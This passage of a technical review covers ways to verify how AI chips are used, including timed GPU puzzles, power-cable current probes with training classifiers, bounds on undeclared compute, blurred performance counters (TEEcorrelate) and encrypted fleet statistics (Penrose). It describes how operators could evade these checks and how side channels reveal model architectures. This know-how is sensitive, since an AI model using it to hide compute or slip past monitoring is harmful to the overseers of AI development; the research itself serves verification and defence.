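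Monfared and colleagues suggest hiding such patterns with padding, random delays or noise. Padding suits the delay-function puzzle well, because the GPU could hold every finished answer until the deadline, so the verifier would learn only whether the answer was on time. Padding would suit hash puzzles less well, because their solving times vary so much by chance that the verifier has to average them over many rounds.

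### What a late answer proves

A late answer is evidence that the chip is busy, but not that it is doing anything forbidden. Training a secret model, answering customers' questions and simulating the weather could all delay the answer equally. The verifier would need a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's, or other evidence, to tell these apart.

The puzzles are most useful for chips declared idle, since any consistent delay contradicts the declaration. For chips with permitted work, the verifier must know how much delay that work should cause. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check that the declared uses add up to all the available computing power. Puzzle delays could help with this accounting, but they can't show that a declared training run used the model and data the operator claims. Cryptocurrency mining is an exception. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to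 Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that proof of work could confirm that chips declared to be mining really are, because mining itself produces the evidence.

An on-time answer also doesn't prove that the GPU is free of hidden work. If puzzles come only occasionally, an operator can pause a hidden job, solve the puzzle and resume. Continuous puzzles prevent this, but with a strict time limit they leave little of the chip's capacity for anything else. If each puzzle takes 19 seconds and the limit is 20, the customer can use only about 5% of the GPU's capacity. An operator who finds a faster way to solve the puzzle can use the time saved for hidden work.

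The memory test is harder to evade by pausing, because the operator can't predict when the data must be back in memory. But it limits only how much memory the operator uses. Ten thousand H100s with 36 gigabytes free on each would have 360 terabytes free in total. At 16 bytes per weight, that is enough to hold the weights and optimizer data of a model with about 22 trillion weights. To prevent training, the verifier would have to fill nearly all of the memory, which would also keep honest customers from using the chip.

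Another GPU could also answer in place of the monitored one. Monfared and colleagues propose making this harder by checking for tiny rounding differences that distinguish one GPU model from another. This check would expose an answer from a different type of chip, but not from a second H100. If the puzzles ran continuously, an operator would need a spare GPU for each one whose answers it faked, and might as well run the hidden job on the spares. But one spare could answer for many chips if the puzzles were short and occasional. The memory test resists this kind of sharing if the verifier gives every GPU a different block of data, because each spare has room for only one block.

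## Measuring power from outside the machine

A timed puzzle still runs on the operator's GPU, and NVML readings pass through the operator's software. A sensor clamped around the GPU's power cable avoids both problems. The GPU draws the energy for its computation through this cable, and the sensor sends its readings straight to a recorder that the verifier owns.

Baker and colleagues propose such separate devices so that the verifier does not have to rely on security features built into the chips. They would pair the sensors with a separate set of secure chips that compare the readings with the operator's declarations. Inspectors could fit the sensors to existing data centres but would need physical access to the machines. Gargiulo and Kulp expect inspectors would probably also have to monitor continuously on site, and that the sensors would need their own protection against tampering.

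### What a current probe records

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that closes around the cable without touching the metal inside. When the current changes, the magnetic field around the cable changes too, which produces a voltage in the loop. Their probe picked up changes that repeat anywhere from 34 times a second to 30 million times a second. A constant current produces no signal, so the probe can't distinguish a GPU that draws a steady 300 watts from one that draws a steady 600. It also can't measure memory use, temperature or network traffic.

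The probe shows how the current fluctuates as the GPU moves from one kernel to the next. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, the signal dropped sharply whenever the GPU waited between steps of a network, which marked where each step ended. The signal depended mainly on the type and size of each operation and hardly at all on the numbers in it. At such rates, a power recording is therefore much more likely to reveal a model's architecture than its weights.

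### Recognizing training

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200, at a nominal 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights each, and 25 other workloads, such as sorting, multiplying matrices and sitting idle. They recorded each language model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training.

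Two random forests, similar to Rahman and Tajdari's, classified the recordings. The first separated AI work from other work, and the second separated training from inference. Most of the 30 features they used described how the signal's power was spread across frequencies, and none depended on the signal's overall strength. On AI models absent from their training data, the forests labelled 97% of the recordings correctly, compared with 55% for always answering "training". The macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to training, inference and other work, was 0.955.

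Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, which adjusts the weights. The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy with matrix multiplications. The update does little arithmetic on each weight but reads and writes many numbers, so memory speed probably limits it. During the update, the current briefly fluctuates less and more slowly, which doesn't happen during inference.

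One of the researchers' tests measures the depth of this pause:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (typical value),

where both quantities describe the strength of the fluctuations. If the strength is usually 10 and falls to 3 during the update, the depth is 0.7. The test then checks the frequencies within the pause to distinguish an update from an idle moment. A sensor that did this calculation itself could delete the recording and keep only two numbers from each five seconds.

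In this and later studies, detectors caught most disguised training, though less reliably when the disguise was unfamiliar. Disguises usually made training less efficient.

The 97% figure may not carry over to commercial services, because every inference recording showed the GPU reading prompts, never writing an answer token by token. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. One flagged every window of ordinary prompt reading as training, while the other flagged 2.4%. Kimpson used a much smaller model and a different recording setup, which may explain part of the difference, but a verifier could not have known in advance which classifier to trust.

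### How much detail the sensor needs

Almost all of the useful signal was at low frequencies. Less than 1.5% of the signal's power lay above 20 kHz (20,000 cycles a second) in every phase of training and in inference. Kimpson found the same pattern in training, with 99.3% of the variation below 20 kHz.

To capture a fluctuation, a sensor must take more than two readings per cycle, so one that takes 38,000 readings a second can record frequencies up to about 19 kHz. Gargiulo and Kulp thinned their recordings to see how much accuracy they would lose:

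| Readings a second | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 1.2 million | 95.8% | 0.944 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

Cutting the sampling rate 256-fold lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The verifier therefore has little reason to ask for the full recording, at least for undisguised work, the only kind this comparison covered. At two bytes per reading, the full rate produces 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day, enough to carry the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model in two hours. The lower rate produces 6.6 gigabytes a day and would need three weeks to carry the same model, but it still produces almost 7,000 times as much data as the nine NVML readings.

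The limit should be part of the sensor's hardware, so that the customer doesn't have to trust the verifier to discard data later. An electrical filter placed before the recorder would remove the higher frequencies before anyone could store them, and both sides could inspect the filter and seal it in place. Taking fewer readings without a filter isn't enough, because fast fluctuations then appear as slow ones. A sensor that takes 40,000 readings a second, for example, records a 41 kHz ripple as a 1 kHz ripple, so some information from the higher frequencies survives, mixed in with the rest.

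Nobody yet knows whether such a sensor would protect a model's architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether slower recordings still reveal training, but not what else they reveal. Earlier attacks give reason to doubt that it would. The magnetic sensor in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* took 47,000 readings a second, only about a quarter more than the slowest rate in the table. The researchers used its signal to reconstruct the sequence of steps exactly for 40 of 64 test networks. They warned that a lower rate would make short events, such as small matrix multiplications, difficult to capture.

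Large language models have fewer short events. Qwen3-14B, one of the models in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, has 40 layers, and its recorded step times imply that a forward pass takes at most about 0.2 seconds. Each layer then lasts about 5 milliseconds, long enough for 190 readings at the slower rate. That is probably enough to see where one layer ends and the next begins.

Much slower readings have also exposed architectures. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used an energy counter on CPUs that gave 1,000 readings a second. In tests on 1,152 network designs new to the attack, it recovered the layer structure with 99.75% accuracy. The attack is easier on a CPU than on a GPU because a CPU takes longer to run each layer. *Energon* needed only seven readings a second, collected over two minutes of repeated inference, to tell known models apart on a GPU. When its researchers reported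 the problem, Nvidia replied that telemetry should be disabled for more sensitive uses.

A sensor limited to 38,000 readings a second would therefore reveal clearly less than the full recording, particularly about the weights, but it might still reveal a customer's architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, so other researchers could test this by training an attack on 16 of the models and trying to reconstruct the seventeenth.

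The sensor may also work at much lower rates. In Gargiulo and Kulp's data, the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz, which suggests that several hundred readings a second might be enough, but they did not test any rate below 38,000 readings a second. At several hundred readings a second, a 5-millisecond layer would get only two or three readings.

A meter on the power supply of a whole data centre can take readings even less often. In a large training run, the building's power use rises and falls with each training step, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and searched five-minute power records for a cycle of roughly one second, allowing for slow drift. With two or more readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

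Such a meter is too slow to show individual layers, and it measures only the combined power of all the GPUs. It still reveals how long each training step takes, which a competitor could use to help estimate the batch size. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can look like training. The result needs to be confirmed with measurements from a real data centre.

### Comparing the current with declared work

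A verifier can check whether a GPU is doing what its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. Kimpson trained a monitor only on recordings of electrical current during permitted work. In this work, a small language model processed prompts, generated answers and sat idle between requests. The monitor raised an alarm whenever the current departed from the recorded patterns for several seconds.

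In a day of test recordings, it detected all 188 periods of undeclared training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy service could be much higher.

This approach lets an operator have any kind of work approved, including training, but the verifier first needs recordings of all of it. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged every window of prompt reading. A monitor based on recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days, so inspectors would have to witness several sessions of each workload.

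If a developer tries new designs every week, the verifier would accumulate labelled power recordings of the developer's unpublished models. Attackers normally lack such examples when they target unusual designs. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, so the developer would have to disclose still more to clear up a false alarm.

### How much undeclared work a meter can rule out

The earlier method estimated a training run's size from its power use, using a figure for the energy used per unit of computation that was calibrated on known runs. An operator can change how much energy each unit uses, so *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work a power reading can still rule out.

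The uncertainty is large because the energy used per operation varies. On an A100, an older data-centre GPU, it varied 13.5-fold with numerical precision and almost twofold with the values in the calculation. It also depends on the chip's voltage, which changes with its clock speed. A power meter doesn't measure any of these factors, so anyone relying on it has to accept any total that an honest operator could have produced.

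The researchers call the remaining uncertainty β:

β = (most undeclared computation that the reading can't rule out) / (most computation the chip could do in that time at the declared precision).

If β is 0, the reading rules out all undeclared work. If β is 1, the undeclared work could be as large as the chip's entire declared capacity. β can exceed 1 because chips perform low-precision operations faster than high-precision ones.

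Two limits determine β. The undeclared work must fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, and its energy must fit within the uncertainty about the declared work. The energy limit is

(*h* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) + *b*) / *u*,

where *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the most and least energy that a declared operation might need, *b* is the uncertainty in the chip's background power, spread over its full capacity, and *u* is the least energy that an undeclared operation might need. For 16-bit declared work, the worst case occurs at *h* = 0.42. In picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, the limit is then

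(0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) + 0.132) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16.

The figure of 1.16 assumes the worst value for every unknown at once, which may be impossible in practice. In the researchers' test runs, the energy check missed undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, so a power meter gives only weak evidence of how much computation the chip did.

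The calculation uses only the total energy for the period, which reveals very little about a model. To reduce β, the verifier needs other information or assumptions. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the verifier adds | What the customer discloses | β |
|---|---|---|
| A check of the declared work's precision | The precision | 1.16 |
| Readings of the clock speed and of where the chip keeps its data | Two more facts about the chip's activity | Not calculated |
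| Re-execution of the declared work | The program, the weights and the inputs | 0.34 |
| An assumption that undeclared work costs at least as much energy as a typical language-model layer | Nothing more | 0.071 |
| An assumption that the chip was active throughout | Nothing more | 0.059 |

Even the top row takes for granted that the declared work really ran, which a power meter can't confirm.

Re-execution exposes far more of the customer's information than any other step, because the verifier needs the actual model and data to repeat the work, although a sealed site could limit who sees them. It reduces β from 1.16 to 0.34. The further reduction to 0.059 reveals none of the customer's secrets, but it holds only if the assumptions about the undeclared work are right. Kimpson and colleagues present the result as a case study, not a general guarantee.

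Re-execution also depends on knowing the clock speed. Without it, the verifier can't tell how much energy the work should have taken on the customer's chip, and β stays at about 1. If a customer handed over its model before the verifier could reliably read the clock, it would reveal its most valuable secret with almost no benefit to verification.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to establish the clock speed, none of them ready for use. The chip could sign its own clock readings, the data centre could lock all its chips to a fixed speed, or an antenna could pick up the clock's radio emissions. Locking the clock would reveal the least. An antenna could reveal much more, since Xiao and colleagues used one to recover architectures.

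Measuring background power directly would also reduce β from 0.059 to 0.030, while revealing almost nothing about a customer's model. Background power accounts for about 70% of the uncertainty remaining in the last row.

Even 0.059 amounts to a lot of computing in a large cluster. If the figure applied to each of 100,000 A100s, the undeclared work could reach about 6 × 10^25 operations in a year, six times the EU's threshold. Kimpson and colleagues measured one chip at a time and leave open how to combine the uncertainty for many chips. They also read energy use from the A100's own counter. A meter outside the machine would include power-supply losses and cooling energy, which would make β larger.

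## Hiding or blurring performance counters: TEEcorrelate

A chip's performance counters can give a verifier an exact count of the computation it did, unlike a power meter. That precision also helps attackers, so chip makers have mostly blocked observers from reading the counters. *TEEcorrelate* (Weissteiner, Rauscher et al., 2025) proposes a compromise for ordinary processors (CPUs), in which the operator can still read the counts but gets them late and slightly wrong. The paper's calculations suggest that this would protect encryption keys well. It would do much less to hide a neural network's architecture unless a chip maker changed the settings drastically.

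### Switching the counters off

Nvidia restricted its counters after Naghibijouybari and colleagues used them in 2018 to infer parts of a neural network. NVIDIA (2018) rated the flaw's severity as low, at 2.2 out of 10, and noted that an attacker would need access to the same machine. Drivers released in early 2019 let only administrators read the counters, according to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*. Recent Linux drivers let an administrator grant access to a chosen user or group, so a monitoring program could read the counters without having full control of the machine.

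These restrictions protect a customer from other users of the machine but not from its administrator. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which extends a trusted execution environment (TEE) to the GPU, goes further by disabling the counters, because they "could be used to infer the behavior of the device". It also lets remote-management equipment read only anonymous information about the card's health.

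A separate development mode gives programmers access to the counters again, but NVIDIA's *Known Issues* says that the company's kernel profiler does not work in any confidential mode. Wave, the system for checking a model's size, depends on that profiler, so a provider can't use Wave in its current form on a GPU running in confidential mode.

Intel and AMD face the same problem with their CPUs. Both sell processors that can run a customer's whole virtual machine inside a TEE, out of reach of the host (the operator's own software on the server). Intel's version, TDX, hides the virtual machine's counts from the host.

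AMD took longer to do so. *CounterSEVeillance* (Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) found 228 kinds of event that the host could count inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's version, SEV-SNP. AMD confirmed in *Performance Counter Side Channel* (2024) that SEV-SNP did not protect the counters, and promised a remedy from the Zen 5 generation onwards. It had introduced the remedy by February 2026, according to *SNPeek* (2026), its bulletin about a leak-measuring toolkit of the same name. Linux did not fully support the feature when two AMD engineers, Shukla and Das, described it in *Hardware-Assisted PMU Virtualization* (2026).

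Hiding a virtual machine's counters from the host can still leave its activity exposed. In *Uncovering Security Vulnerabilities in Intel® Trust Domain Extensions*, Mandal, Shukla and colleagues counted only events from the host's own processes, on a processor core shared with a TDX virtual machine. These processes competed with the virtual machine for the core, so its activity changed the host's counts. A classifier used those changes to tell nine benchmark programs apart, with accuracy from 64% to 100% depending on the program.

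### What the operator loses

Cloud companies use performance counters to manage how customers share servers. Virtual machines on one server compete for its cache, a small store of fast memory, and one that uses too much slows down the rest. When the counters show a problem, such as more than 1,500 cache misses in a millisecond, scheduling software can move one of the virtual machines elsewhere. Counters can also help with billing, because they show how much of a shared resource each customer used.

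Counters also help to catch abuse. The internet company Cloudflare reads seven of them every 50 milliseconds to detect customers' programs that attempt Spectre, an attack that tricks a processor into revealing other programs' data. Weissteiner and colleagues report that this method missed no attacks and raised false alarms in 0.61% of cases. If the operator can't count events inside a TEE, an attacker can run the same attack there with much less risk of detection.

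Programmers discussed this loss on the Linux kernel mailing list (2022) while planning support for TDX. One worried that the host's data would have gaps that its software would not detect. Another pointed out that a host sometimes needs to measure how a guest affects the whole system, for instance by using up memory bandwidth.

A verifier checking compliance with AI rules has a similar need. It wants to learn one fact about a protected workload, and if the chip hides every counter, the verifier has to find that fact another way.

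### Adding noise from inside

Customers can disguise their counts on existing processors. *Protecting Confidential Virtual Machines from Hardware Performance Counter Side Channels* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Aegis, a program that runs inside the customer's virtual machine and creates extra events to confuse an observer.

TEEcorrelate first shows why a customer might want performance counters hidden or blurred. In its test, the host read four counters while a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor ran one of 30 well-known neural networks. A classifier used these readings to recover the network's sequence of layers with 90.5% accuracy. Similar attacks identified which of 45 websites a user had opened and how many keys the user had pressed.

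Aegis works in three steps:

1. It runs the customer's application with different secrets and measures how much each counter reveals. On the AMD processor, only 137 of 1,903 available events responded to activity in the virtual machine in the website test.
2. It searches for short sequences of instructions that raise the most revealing counts.
3. While the application runs, it executes random amounts of these instructions. A formula from differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published data reveals, sets the amounts.

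Aegis cut the accuracy of the attacks from more than 90% to about 2%. It added about 3% to the application's running time and 7% to processor use.

Weissteiner and colleagues object that Aegis runs extra instructions to produce its noise, which slows the customer's workload. These instructions also raise the counts, giving the provider a biased picture of what its machines are doing. Finally, a malicious host can interrupt the virtual machine after every instruction, read the counters each time, and discard the events that came from Aegis.

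The last objection matters only if the host is willing to attack its customer. Lou and colleagues assumed a provider that reads the counters but otherwise keeps to its contract, and their tests support the method against such a provider. The bias is a more general problem for monitoring. A verifier estimating the size of a training run would have to guess how many of the counted operations were noise, and the customer alone would control that number.

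### Releasing counts in windows

TEEcorrelate would have the processor disguise the performance counters. The processor would keep the true counts in protected storage while the virtual machine runs, and copy them to the host only at the end of a window, which the researchers recommend setting at one million instructions. If the host interrupts the virtual machine before the window ends, it learns nothing new about the counts.

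This blocks the simplest form of the attack. Some encryption software takes one path through its code when a bit of the key is 1 and another when the bit is 0. A host that reads the counters after every instruction can tell which path the software took for each bit and so recover the key. With windows, the host gets only one total for a million instructions and can't tell when each event happened.

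A host could try to fill most of the window with code whose effect on the counters it already knows, such as interrupt handlers, and then subtract that effect. To prevent this, the processor lengthens the window each time the host sends an interrupt. A virtual machine can't use this rule to stay hidden, because its own actions don't lengthen the window.

The delay has very little effect on an honest operator. In the researchers' tests, a virtual machine executed about a million instructions between interrupts during web browsing and about three million while compiling software. A new count is therefore ready almost every time the host regains control, which happens hundreds of times a second.

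### Keeping the error within a fixed margin

A host that can predict all the other events in a window can subtract them from the count and find the secret one, so TEEcorrelate also adds a random error to each count it releases. With the recommended settings, the error is at most 1,024 in either direction.

The processor generates the error by a process like tossing 64 coins. It counts the heads, multiplies by 32, adds a random number from 0 to 31 and subtracts 1,024. Since 32 heads is the most likely result, the error is usually small. Its standard deviation is about 128, and errors near the limit almost never occur. If the error would make the counter go down, the processor repeats the previous value.

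The processor adds each new error to the true running total and not to the last value it reported, so the errors do not build up. Suppose that a program causes exactly 5,000 cache misses in every window:

| Window | True total | Error | Reported total | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | +150 | 5,150 | 5,150 |
| 2 | 10,000 | −90 | 9,910 | 4,760 |
| 3 | 15,000 | +40 | 15,040 | 5,130 |
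| 1,000 | 5,000,000 | −120 | 4,999,880 | Depends on window 999 |

The reported increases vary by hundreds, so no one could spot a single extra miss in window 2. But after 1,000 windows the reported total is within 1,024 of five million, an error of at most 0.02%. If the processor had instead added a separate error to each window's count, the errors would have accumulated, and the total would typically have been wrong by about 4,000.

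For rare events, however, where a counter rises only once in several windows, the reported value tends to be too high because it can never decrease after a large positive error. It still stays within the margin.

### How many repetitions an attacker needs

An attacker who can make the program repeat the same secret step can average out the random errors. Weissteiner and colleagues calculate how many repetitions this takes, assuming the attacker knows everything about the machine except the secret and can choose the best moment to measure.

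Suppose one bit of a key decides whether a single extra event occurs, and an attacker watches whether the reported count rises at the end of the window. The extra event increases the probability of a rise by at most 0.0031. This figure comes from the coin tosses. They produce exactly 32 heads 9.9% of the time, and the processor spreads that probability over 32 possible errors, which gives 0.099 / 32 ≈ 0.0031.

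If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of a rise without and with the extra event, the number of repetitions needed to tell them apart is about

*n* = (*z* × (√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁))²,

where *z* depends on how sure the attacker wants to be. The researchers use *z* = 1.28. With both chances close to one half, this gives

*n* ≈ (1.28 / 0.0031)² ≈ 170,000.

Their more exact calculation gives 166,077 repetitions. They estimate that even then the attacker would have a 19% chance of getting the bit wrong.

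Doubling the maximum error halves the difference between the two chances, which quadruples the number of repetitions the attacker needs. The attacker would need 165 repetitions if the maximum error were 32, and about 42 million if it were 16,384.

By the same formula, if the secret changes the count by 100 instead of one, the number of repetitions falls by a factor of about 10,000, to 17. If it changes the count by several thousand, one reading reveals the secret. Weissteiner and colleagues acknowledge that TEEcorrelate gives no protection in such extreme cases.

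### Results

The researchers applied these figures to four attacks from *CounterSEVeillance*. They calculated the new attack times and did not run the attacks for months.

| What the attacker wants | Time without protection | Time with TEEcorrelate |
|---|---|---|
| A six-digit login code | 18 seconds | 34.7 days |
| The key that generates the login codes | 0.58 seconds | 285.4 days |
| A 4,096-bit RSA encryption key | 7.15 minutes | 824.6 days |
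| A key for HQC, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers | 6.13 minutes | 27.0 days |

The paper's abstract gives a range of one to 775.6 days. The results table gives a longer maximum, which is more credible because 166,077 repetitions of a 7.15-minute attack take 824.6 days.

A login code expires after 30 seconds, so 34.7 days is effectively complete protection. An RSA key may stay in use for years, so the researchers accept that a patient attacker might succeed. However, someone would probably notice if the host constantly interrupted a virtual machine for more than two years.

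Operators could still use the counts. In a simulation of a program that suddenly overloaded the cache, the blurred count crossed the alarm threshold one window after the true count, a delay of less than a millisecond. Cloudflare's readings, taken every 50 milliseconds, would hardly change, because an attack such as Spectre causes far more events than the margin can hide.

No chip maker has built TEEcorrelate, so its overhead is an estimate. The researchers calculate from published instruction timings that blurring six counters takes 954 clock cycles, an overhead of about 0.09% over a window of a million instructions. The design doesn't prevent leaks through power consumption, radio emissions or counters that several processor cores share.

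### What would carry over to AI chips

Weissteiner and colleagues tested neither GPUs nor neural networks, so we can only reason about how useful TEEcorrelate would be for AI chips. The main difficulty is that the counts are so large. In the earlier example, a layer of width 4,096 took 33,554,432 operations per token. An error of 1,024 changes that number by 0.003%, so anyone who could read the counter after each layer would still learn the width.

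The windows are also too short to hide a model's layers. A processor core that executes three billion instructions a second fills a million-instruction window in a third of a millisecond. Lou and colleagues read the counters only once a millisecond in their website attack, so TEEcorrelate might have had little effect on it.

A wider margin would help, but repetition would weaken its protection. An attacker has to force a program to reuse an encryption key, whereas a training run repeats the same architecture in every step without any interference. An observer could detect a difference of a single event per step after 166,077 steps, which would take 19 days at ten seconds per step. Large runs can last longer than that. The window boundaries would also fall at slightly different points in each step, so the observer could combine many steps to work out what happened within a window.

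AMD's usual advice to programmers, to write constant-time code, doesn't solve the problem either. Such code performs the same operations whatever the secret is. Ordinary neural networks already come close to this for their weights and data, since a matrix multiplication takes the same steps whatever numbers it contains. But the architecture determines which operations the chip performs, so code can't hide the architecture without running many unnecessary operations.

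TEEcorrelate's approach suits a different task much better, which is measuring the total size of a training run. Suppose that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and reports its running total once an hour, with an error of up to 10^16. The error corresponds to 25 seconds of work. Over 60 days, 10,000 such chips would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, and their combined error could be at most

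10,000 × 10^16 = 10^20 operations,

or one part in 200,000. A regulator could check a threshold of 10^25 with great confidence, and the reports would contain nothing about individual layers or steps. They would still show roughly when the run started and when it stopped for a long repair.

The regulator couldn't use the hourly totals to tell training from inference, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on changes over seconds, which hourly totals don't show. The regulator would have to treat every operation as possible training or get other evidence about what the chips were doing. Separate totals for each numerical precision would also reveal the model's precision, so the two sides might agree on a single combined count.

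In this arrangement, both sides would have to trust the chip maker. TEEcorrelate's attestation report includes the length of the window and the size of the margin, so a customer can check them before sending data to the machine. The design does not include signatures because the host receives the counts directly and has no reason to falsify them. If a regulator relied on the same counts, the chip would need to sign each report, as in Rahman and Tajdari's design.

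Blurring each GPU's count separately gives less protection in a large cluster. GPUs in the same training run do nearly the same work, so an observer with reports from 10,000 of them can average the reports, and most of the error cancels out. If the errors had the same shape as TEEcorrelate's, the average would typically be wrong by only 1/800 of the margin, or about 0.03 seconds of one chip's work. The hour-long window would still hide the individual steps, but the blurring would add almost no protection. Adding up the chips' counts and blurring only the total would avoid this, as long as nobody could see the separate counts.

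## Encrypted statistics from many GPUs: Penrose

Blurring only a cluster's total works if nobody can see each chip's count. Encryption can hide these counts, because some methods let a computer add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (McDougall, Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes Penrose, a system for collecting performance counters from a very large number of GPUs using such a method.

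Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Nvidia designed Penrose for chip makers, who want to know how customers use today's chips so that they can design better ones. A chip maker can run open models in its own laboratory, but it can't see how heavily GPT, Gemini or Claude uses each part of a chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reports readings for each machine, with serial numbers. Penrose would instead give the chip maker only totals over many users who had opted in, grouped by application. A user could be a company such as OpenAI running its software on rented GPUs.

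### From one kernel to a fleet total

Penrose measures only one kernel in every 10,000. The monitoring software regularly picks a new random starting point so that it doesn't keep measuring the same step of a repeating program. It reads one or two counters at a time and uses only those that Nvidia's profiler can collect in a single pass, which avoids the repeated runs that make Wave's profiling slow. An A100 has 51 such counters, including ones for memory use and cache misses.

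Suppose the counter measures how busy the tensor cores are. The software divides the range from 0 to 100% into 128 bins. If a kernel keeps the tensor cores busy 40% of the time, the software adds one to the 52nd bin. After 10,000 samples, the histogram shows how often each level of activity occurred, but not when or in what order. Kernels in the researchers' tests lasted 30 microseconds on average, so a GPU running continuously would take about 50 minutes to fill one histogram.

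The software then encrypts the 128 numbers with the chip maker's public key. It sends them through Tor, a network that hides the sender's internet address by passing each message through several relays, and it uses a new route for every message. An organization independent of the chip maker runs the aggregation server that receives the messages. This server adds each histogram to an encrypted running total, which it can't decrypt. About once a day it sends the totals to the chip maker, which has the only decryption key.

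| Party | What it receives | What the design hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation server | Encrypted histograms, the name of the counter and a fingerprint of the application | The numbers in the histograms and the senders' addresses |
| Chip maker | Totals for each fingerprint | Individual histograms and who sent them |

### Adding numbers without decrypting them

Penrose uses an encryption method that Pascal Paillier invented in 1999. Multiplying two numbers encrypted this way gives the encrypted sum of the original numbers. A small example with the primes 5 and 7 shows how this works.

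The chip maker multiplies the primes to get *n* = 35. It publishes *n* and keeps the primes secret. To encrypt a number *m*, a user picks a random number *r* and calculates

*c* = 36^*m* × *r*^35 mod 1,225,

where 36 is *n* + 1, 1,225 is *n*², and "mod 1,225" means the remainder after dividing by 1,225. Suppose that one GPU has 3 samples in a certain bin and another has 4. If the first user picks *r* = 2, the 3 becomes 683. If the second picks *r* = 3, the 4 becomes 1,062.

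The aggregation server multiplies the two encrypted numbers:

683 × 1,062 = 725,346, which leaves a remainder of 146.

The chip maker can decrypt 146 because it knows the primes, 5 and 7. It first finds 12, the smallest number divisible by both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1. Raising 146 to the 12th power, mod 1,225, removes the random part and leaves 491. Next, (491 − 1) / 35 = 14. The chip maker then multiplies 14 by 3, which cancels the 12 because 12 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 35. The result is 42, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 35, and 7 is the sum of 3 and 4.

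The method works because exponents add when powers are multiplied: 36³ × 36⁴ = 36⁷. The random number stops the server from identifying a user's value by encrypting every small number itself and comparing the results. With *r* = 3, for example, the first user's 3 would have become 642 instead of 683.

The number 35 is easy to factor, but Penrose uses an *n* of 2,048 bits, more than 600 digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a practical amount of time. The server does one such multiplication for each of the 128 bins. McDougall and colleagues estimate that one server, rented for about $6,000 a year, could handle 100,000 GPUs.

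### Recognizing an application without its name

A chip designer wants separate totals for each application, but the GPU's driver receives only a stream of kernels, without the name of the program or model behind them. Penrose therefore makes a fingerprint from the kernels.

The software takes the names of 10,000 consecutive kernels and cuts the sequence into overlapping runs of eight. If each letter stands for a kernel, the short sequence AAABCCDDDE contains three such runs: AAABCCDD, AABCCDDD and ABCCDDDE. The software hashes every run and keeps only the smallest result. It then repeats this with 99 other hash functions, which gives a fingerprint of 100 numbers.

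This technique is called MinHash. If *A* and *B* are the sets of runs in two sequences, the probability that the two share the same smallest hash is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of runs they have in common divided by the number of different runs in both together. If 90 of the 100 numbers match, about 90% of the runs are probably the same. The aggregation server treats two sequences as the same application when their similarity exceeds 85%, which allows for small changes caused by different inputs. The chip maker receives only a further hash of the 100 numbers, which serves as a label.

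The researchers tested this on 154 AI programs, with 50 sequences from each, and the server matched 95.4% of the sequences to the right program. With sequences of only 500 kernels, it matched 80%.

### Coverage, slowdown and accuracy

Sampling so few kernels is enough only if many people run the same program. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of measuring a particular kernel, the chance of measuring it at least once in *u* runs is

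1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*u*,

which reaches 99% after about 46,000 runs.

McDougall and colleagues simulated a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, each active 10% of the time. They copied kernel recordings from the 154 programs to represent 2,000 applications. They report in their introduction that the system covered more than 99% of the applications' kernels within eight hours, but the detailed results give 8 to 24 hours, depending on which applications are most popular. These times are for one counter, and ten would take about ten days. Because the 2,000 applications were copies, the simulation didn't test whether fingerprints can tell thousands of similar programs apart.

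On a real A100, sampling one kernel in 10,000 slowed the programs by 0.045% on average and 7% at worst. Sampling one in 1,000 slowed them by 7.55% on average, even with outliers excluded.

The team also ran Penrose on 32 A100s for about 20 days. When the GPUs ran eight or more applications, it reached full coverage in 4 to 12 hours, as the simulator had predicted. To test accuracy, the researchers compared sampled histograms of memory traffic with complete ones. They found that 1.4% of the bins were wrong by more than 5%, and those bins accounted for 0.064% of the programs' running time. The sampling therefore works well on research benchmarks, but a commercial fleet with many rarely used programs would take longer to cover.

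### Exact totals and differential privacy

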